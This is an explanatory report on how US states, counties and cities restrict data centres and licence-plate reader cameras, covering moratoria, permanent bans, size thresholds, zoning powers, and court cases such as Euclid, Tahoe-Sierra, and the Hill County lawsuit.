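# State and Local Regulation of AI in the United States: Data Centre Bans, Surveillance Camera Limits and the Law Behind Them

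## What is being restricted, and which governments are restricting it?

Since 2025, states, counties and cities across the United States have restricted two physical parts of the AI economy, data centres and automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs). Data centres are buildings full of computer servers that store data and run software, including AI models. ALPRs are cameras with software that reads the plate of each passing vehicle and stores it with the time and place. Opponents of data centres mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, while opponents of plate readers object to police tracking of ordinary drivers. The two disputes otherwise have little in common, but they often come before the same councils and county boards.

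### What a data centre does, and why AI needs large ones

When someone asks a chatbot a question, almost all of the computing happens in a data centre rather than on their phone or laptop. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government (Scott, 2026), explains that the question travels to the data centre along fibre-optic cables. A switch then directs it to a rack of servers, where a graphics processing unit (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI calculation) computes the reply. Data centres also run email and websites and store company records, so a rule against them usually affects much more than AI.

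*Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a report for Congress (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), attributes roughly half of a data centre's electricity demand to computing equipment and typically another 40 per cent to cooling. The biggest sites are called "hyperscale", but definitions vary. Lawson and colleagues set the minimum at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, while Scott sets it at 5,000 servers and 100,000 square feet. Google built the first hyperscale data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2006.

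AI has changed the scale of data centres. The computing used to train leading models is growing about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. The chips must exchange data rapidly, so builders pack them close together. One standard rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for an ordinary rack. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so operators run liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips, and then either evaporate water in cooling towers or blow outside air over refrigerator coils. The second method uses much less water, so two data centres of the same size can draw very different amounts from a local supply.

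According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in its November 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, is a campus that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), compared with an average of about 800 MW for the city of San Diego. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that Epoch AI expects to exceed 2,200 MW in 2028. Epoch AI's figures for these sites are outside estimates, based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, and it expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

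These data centres do not need to be near their users. A signal travels from Texas to New York in about an eightieth of a second, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer, so developers look first for available power. This leads them to rural counties that have never dealt with the industry. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024. Its central projection for 2030 is 11.8 per cent, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent.

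### What a megawatt threshold means

Many data centre laws apply only above a certain size, and lawmakers often state the size in megawatts. A megawatt is a million watts, and it measures the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment. The amount used over time comes in megawatt-hours (MWh). A site that draws 50 MW without pause for a year, which has 8,760 hours, uses:

50 MW × 8,760 hours = 438,000 MWh

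The average American home bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2022, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *How much electricity does an American home use?* A 50 MW data centre running constantly therefore uses as much electricity as about 40,600 average homes. The same amount would supply about 30,000 homes in Louisiana, where homes use the most, and about 71,000 in Hawaii.

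That sum assumes constant use at full capacity. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of their grid connection capacity on average, because operators reserve a margin for equipment failures and maintenance. If the 50 MW in a law refers to the grid connection, the typical site at the threshold uses the same amount of electricity as 20,000 homes.

A limit in megawatts can refer to the power of the computers alone or of the whole facility. Epoch AI converts the first to the second by multiplying by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. Computers that need 40 MW therefore sit inside a facility that needs about 48 to 56 MW, so the same building can fall above or below a 50 MW limit depending on which quantity the drafters meant. Other governments set limits by floor area or water use instead.

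### What a plate-reader network is

An ALPR network photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate into text, compares it with a "hot list" of wanted plates and alerts police to any match. It counts as AI under Smith and colleagues' definition, which includes visual perception, because it recognises characters, and often a vehicle's type and colour, in photographs. By the end of August 2026 volunteers had mapped more than 137,000 such cameras, over 80 per cent of them from the company Flock Safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026).

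### Which government controls what

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. The states keep a general power to protect health, safety and welfare, and they hand part of it down to counties, cities and, in some states, townships. No single federal statute decides where data centres may go, as Scott notes, and the Congressional Research Service finds no specific federal framework for police use of plate readers. The usual division of labour looks like this:

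| Level | Data centres | Plate readers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Interstate power lines, wholesale electricity, national air and water pollution law, federal land | General rules on investigations and intelligence gathering |
| State | Retail electricity rates, most power plant siting, many air and water permits, state tax breaks | A patchwork of state laws on use; state police |
| County | Zoning of land outside cities; local tax deals | The sheriff's cameras and contracts |
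| City or township | Zoning and building codes within its borders; often the water supply | The local police department's cameras and contracts |

Nearly every row has exceptions. For example, most of the Texas grid exchanges no power with neighbouring states, so the federal energy regulator has no authority over its wholesale market. State agencies also issue many of the permits that federal pollution laws require. But the general pattern holds, and it splits authority awkwardly. A city council can usually refuse a building permit for a data centre, but the electricity rates that worry its residents are usually set by a state utility commission, which usually cannot refuse the permit.

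A city's zoning decisions apply only within its borders. Unincorporated land lies outside any city or town, and its only local government is generally the county, though in some states townships can govern it too. Large data centre sites need hundreds of acres, which are easier to find on unincorporated land.

Tucson, Arizona, faced this limit in August 2025, when its council voted unanimously against annexing the 290-acre site of a data centre known as Project Blue. The site was on unincorporated land, and the developer had wanted to join the city to get its water. Scott writes that the vote did not stop the project, because Pima County had already approved the zoning. It also left Tucson with no say over whether the data centre was built. Without city water, the developer replaced the water-cooled design with a closed-loop air-conditioning system, and by December it had an agreement with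 the local utility for 286 MW.

Surveillance camera policies also differ between neighbouring local governments. In 2026 the city of Newburgh, New York, voted to end its contract with Flock, while the adjacent town of Newburgh, which has a separate government, kept using the company's licence plate readers.

### Bans, pauses and cancelled contracts

Journalists tend to use the word "ban" for several kinds of act that differ in how long they last and whom they bind.

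A ban is a prohibition with no end date. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in the city, with 86 per cent in favour. *Before Breaking Ground*, a Federation of American Scientists guide for local officials, identifies this as the first such ban that American voters enacted directly.

A moratorium stops applications or approvals for a limited time, usually while officials write permanent rules. Denver's council adopted one unanimously in May 2026, and New York's governor imposed one on permits statewide that July. New Orleans created a temporary zoning district that keeps data centres out of the whole city for at least a year, and this report counts it as a moratorium because it is temporary. The permanent rules that follow a moratorium can still be strict. Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2022, then permanently banned data centres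 above 12,500 square feet in 2023.

Under conditional approval, a government still allows data centres but decides on each project individually. Where zoning permits a use "by right", staff issue a permit, without a vote, to any developer who meets the written standards. Fairfax and Loudoun counties in Virginia, at the centre of the world's largest cluster of data centres, now require special approval instead, so each new project must have a public hearing. Approval often comes with conditions on noise, water or distance from homes.

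Tax changes alter what a project costs, and may affect where a developer builds, but they don't prohibit it. In 2025, Minnesota ended its sales-tax exemption for the electricity that data centres buy but kept the exemption for their computers. In 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, required a public vote before the city offers any data centre developer a tax incentive.

A government that cancels a contract is acting as a customer. Cancellation on its own binds nobody else, so a shopping centre or a neighbouring sheriff can keep filming the same traffic, and the city can sign with another supplier later. El Paso, Texas, shut down its 150-camera Flock system in September 2026 by a unanimous council vote. The council dealt with part of this problem by also forbidding officials to deploy cameras again without its approval. Many places have no such rule, and often the council doesn't vote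 on the cancellation either. In Arvada, Colorado, the police chief announced that the city would stop using plate readers.

### From scattered disputes to national movements

Early fights over data centres were local and mostly unconnected. Chandler, Arizona, wrote the first zoning rules specific to them in December 2022, by Scott's account. In 2024 Peculiar, Missouri, a town of about 6,000 people near Kansas City, first changed its zoning to allow a $1.2 billion project and then, after a public outcry, changed it back. Organised opposition was visible by the spring of 2025. Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 188 opposition groups and $98 billion of projects that were either blocked or merely delayed between March and June. (The total lumps the two together, so it says little about how much opponents actually stopped.)

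Local measures appear to have become much more common in 2026. Of 42 that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed, one dated from 2022, two from 2024, six from 2025 and 33 from 2026. The sample omits Groton and Peculiar, and its 2026 figure includes a Nevada ballot measure that had not yet gone to a vote, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Officials told the Federation that residents who had once objected to the noise or location of a particular project had begun to oppose data centres in general. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

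Resistance to plate readers grew later and faster. The village of Scarsdale, New York, ended its Flock contract in August 2025 after more than 400 people signed a petition, King (2025) reported for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against warrantless use of the cameras. Common Dreams put the total at 82 cancelled Flock contracts since 2021, 39 of them in the first five months of 2026, and the Los Angeles police dropped theirs in July, according to *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026). In August 2026, 90 jurisdictions left Flock, four times July's number, according to figures from the campaign group Secure Justice that TechSpot published.

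The Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a separate list, which covers all suppliers from January 2025 and excludes governments that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. It had 284 entries on 22 October 2026, but Newburgh appears twice, so the true figure may be slightly lower. Earlier departures probably explain some of the acceleration, because Flock customers can search the records of other participating communities, and each departure leaves the remaining customers with less to search. Richmond, Virginia, decided in October not to renew its contract because, its mayor said, the tool had become "less useful" once other local governments stopped using it.

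## Where does a county or city get the power to stop a data centre?

A local government can stop a data centre only if its state's constitution or statutes give it the power to do so. The US Constitution does not mention counties or cities, and in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907) the Supreme Court treated them as subdivisions that a state may create, alter or abolish. In 2026, Hill County, Texas, could not find a state provision that authorised its data centre moratorium, which lasted 23 days.

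### From state power to local zoning

States have a general power to protect health, safety and welfare, which lawyers call the police power. They delegate part of it to counties and cities through zoning enabling acts, which let local governments divide land into districts and decide which uses each district allows. The acts also set a procedure, which usually includes public notice and a hearing. Most are based on a model that the US Department of Commerce published in the 1920s.

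The Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926). Euclid, a suburb of Cleveland, had barred industry from part of Ambler's 68 acres. Ambler said the land was worth about $10,000 an acre for industry and only about $2,500 for homes. The Court held that a zoning rule is constitutional unless it is clearly arbitrary and has no substantial relation to public health, safety, morals or general welfare. Local governments can usually meet that standard, so a developer is unlikely to win just by arguing that a restriction on data centres is unwise. Its chances are better if it shows that the government lacked the power to act or followed the wrong procedure.

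A local government's power depends on its state. Under Dillon's rule, which the Iowa judge John Dillon set out in 1868, a local government has only the powers that the state has expressly granted or clearly implied. Under home rule, it can govern its own affairs within the limits of state law. California's constitution lets both cities and counties make any police regulation that does not conflict with state law. Some states treat the two differently. Texas lets cities of more than 5,000 people adopt home-rule charters, but its counties have only specific powers, which for most of them do not include zoning. The Texas city of San Marcos decided in June 2026 to exclude data centres, and could do so by making them ineligible under its zoning laws (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). A state senator promised to contest the exclusion.

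The local ordinance is the last link in the chain, and it lists the uses that each district allows. Older ordinances often leave out data centres, so planners have to decide whether a proposed one counts as a warehouse, an office or something else. Mendocino County, California, had not defined data centres in its code when it paused them in September 2026, according to The Mendocino Voice's *Mendocino County supervisors ban data centers* (2026). By then, local governments had enacted more than 530 laws that ban or restrict data centres, according to a count by the news outlet Heatmap cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*.

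### How a California county makes a lawful pause

Writing new zoning rules takes months, and a developer could get a permit in the meantime. Section 65858 of California's Government Code (reproduced on FindLaw) lets a city council or county board prevent this with an "interim ordinance". The ordinance can prohibit any use that may conflict with a zoning proposal that officials are studying or intend to study within a reasonable time, even if the permanent rules have not been drafted.

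The statute requires a four-fifths vote to pass an interim ordinance, so any two members of a five-member board of supervisors can block one. The ordinance lapses after 45 days unless the board gives public notice, holds a hearing and extends it by another four-fifths vote. The City of Sebastopol's published copy of the statute allows two extensions, the first for 10 months and 15 days and the second for a year. Ten days before each expiry, the board must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem that prompted the ordinance.

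San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, approved a 45-day moratorium for its unincorporated land on 17 November 2026, according to Maripuu (2026), in *San Mateo County supervisors approve temporary data center moratorium*. That is the initial term under section 65858. If the supervisors used every extension that the section allows, the pause would last about two years:

| Stage | Longest term | Latest end date for San Mateo County |
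|---|---|---|
| Urgency ordinance | 45 days | 1 January 2027 |
| First extension | 10 months and 15 days | Mid-November 2027 |
| Second extension | 1 year | Mid-November 2028 |

Imperial County, on the Mexican border, has already gone through the first two stages. Its supervisors adopted a 45-day pause under section 65858 on 16 June 2026 (Beyond Borders News, *Imperial County Supervisors Approve Data Center Moratorium*). In July they voted unanimously to extend it to 365 days (inewsource, 2026), about the combined length of the original term and the first extension.

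Besides having enough votes, the board must justify the pause in writing. California's Attorney General explained in a letter to local officials, *Urgency Ordinances and Ministerial Approval of Housing Projects* (2023), that the ordinance must contain findings that there is a "current and immediate threat" to health, safety or welfare and that approving more permits would cause that threat. Without these findings, the ordinance is invalid.

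In 2016 Huntington Park, a small city in Los Angeles County, adopted a 45-day pause on new charter schools and then extended it by 10 months and 15 days, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A state appeal court struck the pause down in 2019. The city had cited inquiries from people who might want to open schools, but the court did not accept that these were an immediate threat. A county that pauses data centres before any developer has applied could face the same objection. Mendocino's supervisors began drafting their ordinance "just in case", in the words of The Mendocino Voice's *Mendocino County supervisors move toward data center moratorium* (2026).

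In a 1999 case about San Juan Capistrano, another California appeal court held that an interim ordinance cannot stop officials from processing applications, because processing alone threatens nobody. Imperial County's pause fits that ruling because staff still accept and process data centre applications, but the county cannot approve them.

### Hill County: a pause without the power to impose one

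Hill County is a rural county south of Fort Worth. Its governing board, the commissioners court, has five members, including its chair, the county judge. Data centre developers did not have to tell the county anything. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the county judge, Shane Brassell, knew of at least eight planned data centres only through word of mouth about farmers who had sold their land.

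On 12 May 2026 the court voted 3–2 for a one-year moratorium on new data centres, power generation and large battery projects on unincorporated land. Supporters wanted time to study the effects on water, electricity and emergency services. The county attorney, David Holmes, warned them that Texas counties might not have the authority. Brassell and Commissioner Jim Holcomb both voted for the moratorium, but according to the lawsuit that followed, Brassell called it "illegal" at the same meeting and Holcomb said it was "against the law", as KERA News reports in *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*.

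They had good reason for doubt. Three years earlier, Franklin County had asked the state's attorney general whether it could impose a moratorium on solar farms. Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023) found no statute that specifically allowed one. Franklin County had pointed to state laws on roads, but these cover matters such as traffic, maintenance and weight limits, and a solar farm moratorium goes well beyond them. One of its commissioners had cited a health law under which counties "may enforce any law that is reasonably necessary to protect the public health". The opinion took "enforce" to mean applying an existing law, so the county could not use the statute to make a new one. Such opinions are advisory and do not bind courts, and this one considered only the statutes that Franklin County and its supporters had raised. Still, its reasoning applies equally to data centres.

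The developer RCM Hill sued Hill County, Brassell and the two commissioners who had voted with him on 27 May. RCM Hill was planning a 1,235 MW data centre, Project Aquila, and had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million. It had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for farmland appraised at roughly $7,100, according to Lakelander's *Developer sues over data center moratorium* (2026). It also had a letter from the county judge confirming that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit. If paused, the project could lose its place in a planning round run by ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, and get its electricity up to two years late. The complaint put potential damages above $100 million, according to KXXV's *$100M lawsuit filed against Hill County officials over data center moratorium*.

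According to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), RCM Hill claimed that the county had acted *ultra vires* (beyond its legal powers), taken property without paying for it, denied due process and interfered with existing contracts. The *ultra vires* claim was probably the most dangerous for the county, because RCM Hill could win on it by proving only that no Texas law allowed a county to impose the pause. It did not have to prove that the pause was unreasonable or that it had lost money.

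The commissioners repealed the moratorium unanimously on 4 June and replaced it with a checklist. Developers of large industrial projects must now give the county information about water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and notify nearby residents and local media. Brassell said the checklist rested on various state statutes and was on firmer legal ground (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). He still considered the moratorium a success because it had bought time and some of the less desirable projects had left the county. K&L Gates, a law firm that advises developers and investors, noted that the county's authority for the checklist was also in question. Even if the county can demand the information, it may not be able to use it to refuse a project.

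The lawsuit continued after the county repealed its moratorium. County officials had hoped for a quick dismissal, but on 9 June Holmes told a public meeting that the company had given no sign of dropping the case, according to Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026). RCM Hill argued that the damage had begun when the county adopted the moratorium. The company withdrew the suit by mid-July under a settlement in which the county agreed to pay $100,000 towards the company's legal fees, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*. That was a thousandth of the sum in dispute, and no judge had decided whether the moratorium was lawful. The threat of a lawsuit may still deter other counties. Robert Paterson, a land-use specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, predicted that no other Texas county would now try a moratorium,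 as quoted in Borders's *Rural counties face hurdles over data centers* (2026).

### Hood County: special powers, but perhaps not enough

Hood County, also near Fort Worth, has more control over development than most Texas counties. A 1999 state law gave it special powers to protect Lake Granbury and the Brazos River, which it uses to review concept plans for large projects. By June 2026 developers had proposed eight data centres there, covering more than 7,600 acres, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Data Centers Threaten To Change Small Texas County* (2026).

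Commissioner Dave Eagle argued that a power to protect the watershed must include a power to pause projects that threaten it. The county's lawyers disagreed. At a February meeting on the proposal, the county attorney revealed a letter from state lawmakers urging the attorney general to investigate any county that tried to impose a moratorium, The Texas Tribune reported. Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers* identifies the signatories as Senator Paul Bettencourt and Representative Jared Patterson. The lawmakers relied partly on a statute that regulates moratoria by cities but doesn't mention counties, which they took as a sign that counties had no power to impose them.

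The commissioners rejected a moratorium 3–2 that day and again, by the same margin, two weeks later. After the second vote, they asked the attorney general whether the county could impose a moratorium (KERA News, *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium*, 2026). The Texas Secretary of State listed a similar question from Delta County alongside Hood's. Hood County was still waiting for an answer on 11 August, according to Love's *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (2026).

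Meanwhile, the county used the powers it was more confident of having. In March it required developers to disclose more about water and energy, and cut the share of a site that buildings and paving may cover from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. On a site the size of Fort Spunky, a proposed 862-acre campus, that reduces the area they may cover from 431 acres to 86. Matt Long, who helped to write the rules as a member of a citizens' advisory commission, admitted that he wanted them strict enough "so none of them come". A developer could quote that remark to argue that the rules amount to a ban. The commissioners later revoked their approval of Fort Spunky's concept plan after a local utility refused to supply the project with water, and its developer sued.

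In another case, the developers of two campuses, Project Red and Project Yellow, sued Hood County, arguing that their plans won automatic approval when the county missed a 30-day deadline in state law. The county replied that the deadline did not apply to concept plans, and a state judge dismissed the suit on 21 July, as reported in KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). The ruling gives the county more time to review projects but does not settle whether it can pause them.

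### Projects that are already under way

Even a government with full zoning power may be too late to stop a particular project. Once a developer has a vested right, the government must judge the project by the earlier rules. States differ on when a developer gains that right.

In California, a developer is generally protected from new rules only after it has a building permit and has done substantial work in reliance on it. The state's Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976). Avco lost because it had no building permit for the homes it planned, even though it had spent more than $2 million on the development, including roads and grading. Texas generally applies the rules in force on the day a developer files its first permit application. If a city adopted a moratorium a week after that application, it could therefore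 stop the project in California but might not affect it in Texas.

This encourages developers to file early wherever an application is enough to protect them. It also explains why opponents want a pause to take effect immediately. RCM Hill, however, had no application to file, because Hill County required no permit.

### When a restriction becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay when they take private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. Since *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), owners have been able to bring such claims against local governments directly in federal court.

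A rule that permanently removes all economically beneficial use of land is nearly always a taking, under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). For less restrictive rules, courts weigh the factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Courts consider how much money the owner loses, how much the rule interferes with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the kind of government action involved. A rule that spreads burdens widely for the public good is easier to defend than one that resembles a physical seizure.

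*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) applied these ideas to moratoria. A planning agency had halted building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a plan to protect the water. Landowners argued that losing all use of their land during that time was enough by itself to entitle them to payment. The Court disagreed, six to three. Land under a temporary halt keeps much of its value because the owner can expect to use it later, so courts must apply the *Penn Central* factors. The majority added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism".

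RCM Hill, which had contracts to buy the land but did not own it, pleaded both kinds of taking and claimed that the pause had made its purchase rights worthless. If the land was worth $100,000 an acre with a data centre and $7,100 without one, a permanent ban would have destroyed 93 per cent of the land's value. That is not a total loss, because the fields could still grow crops. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that, by the owner's account, cut the value of a brickyard by 92.5 per cent, from about $800,000 to $60,000. The company had a better argument about expectations, because the county had told it in a letter that it needed no permit, but the pause was due to last only a year. RCM Hill would probably have struggled to recover anything like $100 million for a taking, though the county would still have had to pay lawyers to defend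 the claim.

The company could still pursue its claim after the repeal. Under *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), a government must pay for the period in which a rule took property, even if it has since withdrawn the rule. For Hill County that period was 23 days, so the repeal greatly reduced how much the county could owe.

### States that forbid excluding a lawful use

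In some states a local government may decide where data centres go but cannot easily keep them out altogether. Pennsylvania's courts generally expect each municipality's zoning to allow every lawful use somewhere within its borders, unless it shares a zoning plan with its neighbours. A municipality that excludes a use completely has to prove that doing so protects public health, safety or welfare. A developer that successfully challenges an exclusion can get permission to build on its chosen site. A township may therefore be better off setting aside an industrial district for data centres, with conditions attached, than banning them entirely.

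Michigan's rule is narrower. Its zoning statute bars a local government from completely prohibiting a land use if there is a "demonstrated need" for it in that community or the surrounding area, unless the use is unlawful or no suitable site exists.

That rule was at issue in Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a data centre that Related Digital wanted to build. The developer and the landowners sued within days, alleging exclusionary zoning. The township settled in October and allowed the project, a campus of about 1.4 GW for OpenAI and Oracle. In return the township got limits on noise, a cooling system that reuses water, and about $14 million for uses including fire services and farmland preservation.

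The settlement left open whether the area around Saline needed the data centre. Data centres do not have to be near their users, so the township could have argued that the need for this one was national and that nobody had shown a local need. The developer could have answered that Michigan's own businesses and universities use computing. The small township would have had to pay for a long court case to find out which argument would succeed.

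### Public notice and the limits on voters

State laws generally specify how officials must advertise a zoning hearing, and a court may void the resulting decision, whatever its merits, if they do it wrongly. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for more than 2,000 acres of data centres beside the Manassas battlefield, because Prince William County had not advertised the hearing properly. Residents had sued to stop the data centres, but a developer could use the same kind of error to overturn a ban. California's urgency procedure reduces this risk for the first 45 days, because section 65858 requires notice and a hearing only when officials extend the pause.

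Voters can sometimes act directly, but they generally have no more power over land use than their local government has. A vote in Hill County could not have given the county authority that its commissioners lacked. Many states also let voters make general rules but leave decisions on individual permits to officials. New Jersey forbids zoning by initiative or referendum.

California is more permissive of local bans. In *Associated Home Builders v. City of Livermore* (1976), its Supreme Court held that voters can adopt a zoning rule by initiative without the notices and hearings that a council would need. The state also has no general rule against excluding a lawful business, and in 2013 the same court let Riverside ban medical marijuana dispensaries from the whole city. These precedents help explain why Monterey Park could ask its voters for a permanent ban. Its council imposed a moratorium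 in January 2026 and then put the ban on the June ballot, and the developer that had prompted the dispute withdrew its application, Pasadena Now reported. Under California law, changing an ordinance that voters adopted generally requires another public vote, so a later council could not easily repeal such a ban.

### Why a pause is usually safer than a ban

In most places a temporary pause is easier to defend in court than a permanent ban. *Tahoe-Sierra* makes it harder to win compensation for a pause, and a pause is less likely to count as the total exclusion that Michigan forbids. Needing time to study an unfamiliar industry is a plausible public purpose for a pause, even if the study later finds little harm, whereas a ban has to be justified by the harm itself. A short pause may also expire before a court rules on a challenge, although a claim for damages can continue.

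This advantage disappears where state law restricts pauses. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that townships could not suspend development while they revised their plans, because the state's planning law did not give them that power. A Pennsylvania municipality can instead declare its zoning defective and take 180 days to correct it. New Jersey allows a moratorium on development applications only if a qualified health professional certifies a clear and imminent danger to residents' health, and for no more than six months.

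Repeated extensions also weaken a county's case. A county that cites the need for study should be able to show progress after a year, especially given the Supreme Court's warning about longer moratoria. San Mateo County's supervisors will have to hold a hearing and get four votes around the turn of the year to extend the county's pause beyond the first 45 days.

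## What have counties, cities and local voters adopted against data centres?

Several hundred American communities have stopped new data centres, most only temporarily. These pauses typically last between a few months and two years. Permanent bans are much rarer, although voters in five places approved them in November 2026.

### What the national counts include

The Information, a technology news outlet, counted more than 300 local bans and moratoria by June 2026. By 7 October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a ban or moratorium, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Heatmap's September figure was above 530, but it counted laws rather than communities and included laws that only restrict data centres. For example, a city that pauses applications, extends the pause and then tightens its zoning is one community but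 has passed three laws. KGTV's figure may include communities whose pause has since ended, because it covers those that have passed a moratorium.

The country has about 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so 500 is little more than 1 per cent of them. Developers have no interest in many of the rest, so the share of attractive locations closed to them is probably higher.

Some places keep data centres out without passing new laws. Alachua County, Florida, told residents in June 2026 that its existing plan and development code disallowed large data centres (*Highlights from the June 9, 2026 County Commission Meeting*, 2026). A tracker of new laws would probably not include this restriction.

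The Federation of American Scientists collected 42 local measures during its research, including 14 moratoria and 23 zoning ordinances from 24 states. It calls the collection "not an exhaustive list", so the national mix may be different, and the collection is more useful for comparing how measures are designed than for counting them.

### How a county writes a ban

Jackson County, in the Florida Panhandle, went from proposing a pause on data centres to banning them in four weeks. Its commissioners voted on 26 May 2026 to pursue a temporary moratorium, told staff on 9 June to turn the draft into a prohibition, and adopted it on 23 June, according to the county's *Jackson County BOCC Regular Meeting Highlights* (2026). Some residents thought the commissioners were moving too quickly, WUSF's *Data centers in Jackson County are officially banned* (2026) reported.

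The draft that Jackson County, Florida (2026) prepared between the two June meetings is a good guide to what such a law has to cover. It defines a data centre as any site that mainly contains equipment for handling digital information and relies on cooling or similar systems to keep that equipment running. The definition expressly includes cryptocurrency mining, ordinary cloud computing and AI. It also covers generators, batteries and other structures that serve a data centre, even on a neighbouring plot, which makes it harder for a developer to build a campus piece by piece.

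A definition that broad could cover a hospital's server room, so the draft exempts computer rooms that mainly serve an office, school, hospital or farm on the same premises. It also exempts phone and internet networks, public utilities and government emergency facilities. Operators of existing data centres may repair and replace equipment, but they may not expand or "intensify" the facilities, a term that includes any increase in electrical demand. An operator who replaced ordinary racks with AI racks, which draw about ten times as much power, would probably break the rule even without enlarging the building.

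County staff may not accept, review or approve applications. Imperial County's pause in California is milder because staff there still process the paperwork. The ban also covers applications already filed, unless the developer holds a final permit or can prove a vested right. The draft states that it does not attempt to regulate electricity rates, which are under the authority of the state's Public Service Commission.

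The ban has no end date, though the commissioners can repeal it. Before adopting it, they deleted a clause that would have let them exempt individual projects. They also ordered staff to propose rules on where and how large data centres may be built, or at least to report on progress, within 180 days, by about 20 December 2026. The county may therefore still allow some data centres, as it might after a moratorium. But if the commissioners do nothing, the ban stays in force, whereas a moratorium would expire.

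Woodford County, Kentucky, which has some of the state's most valuable Thoroughbred horse farms, adopted a permanent ban on data centres on 8 September 2026. The same ordinance bans landfills and large battery storage systems. No developer had proposed a data centre there. James Kay, the county's elected head, preferred a ban to regulations because developers might look for loopholes, according to *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center* (Niemeyer, 2026). He also wanted to avoid a dispute like the one that had divided nearby Mercer County. Kay was open to changing the rules if data centres become cleaner and less intrusive.

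By then, only a dozen local governments had enacted permanent bans in 2026, according to a National League of Cities tracker that Niemeyer cites. Trackers can miss small governments, but pauses would far outnumber bans even if the true number of bans were several times higher.

### Where to set the size limit

A size limit lets a council keep out an AI campus without affecting a local company's servers. Volusia County, Florida, voted 6–0 in October 2026 to ban data centres with an expected monthly peak load of at least 50 MW on its unincorporated land. It took the figure from a new state law's definition of a large data centre, according to 93.1 Coast Country's *Volusia County Council Prohibits Large-Scale Data Centers in Unincorporated Lands*. Because the rule uses peak load, a site expected to average 30 MW but peak at 55 MW would be banned.

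Palm Beach County, further south, set the same 50 MW limit in a one-year moratorium that its commissioners adopted unanimously on 24 September. Dorsainvil (2026) reported in *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium on new hyperscale AI data* that officials are to use the year to research and draft regulations. Two months earlier, the county had rejected Project Tango, a 600 MW proposal.

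A developer could try to stay under a limit by splitting a campus into several smaller data centres. On 15 December, voters in Mandan, North Dakota, will decide on a measure to prevent this, which would prohibit any data centre, or several data centres together, with a total demand of 25 MW or more. To address gradual growth, Volusia County's ban forbids any expansion that would take an existing site past 50 MW.

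Other places set their thresholds by floor area. Hollis, Maine, will vote on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium that originally covered data centres of 25,000 square feet or more. In November the town's select board cut that threshold to 2,500 square feet (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). That area is smaller than a tennis court, and access roads and car parks count towards the total, so the moratorium would cover almost any purpose-built data centre.

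### How long the pauses last

Mendocino County's supervisors began with 45 days, the longest first term that California law allows, and passed it 5–0, according to The Mendocino Voice. Allen County, Kentucky, chose two years, as WNKY's *Allen County pauses data center development for two years* reported. Most others fall in between:

| Place | Length | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Marshalltown, Iowa | 4 months | Council still debating permanent rules in November |
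| Memphis, Tennessee | 135 days | Passed after an 18-month version failed |
| Minneapolis, Minnesota | 6 months | Leaves out downtown |
| Edmonson County, Kentucky | 1 year | Also covers cryptocurrency mines |
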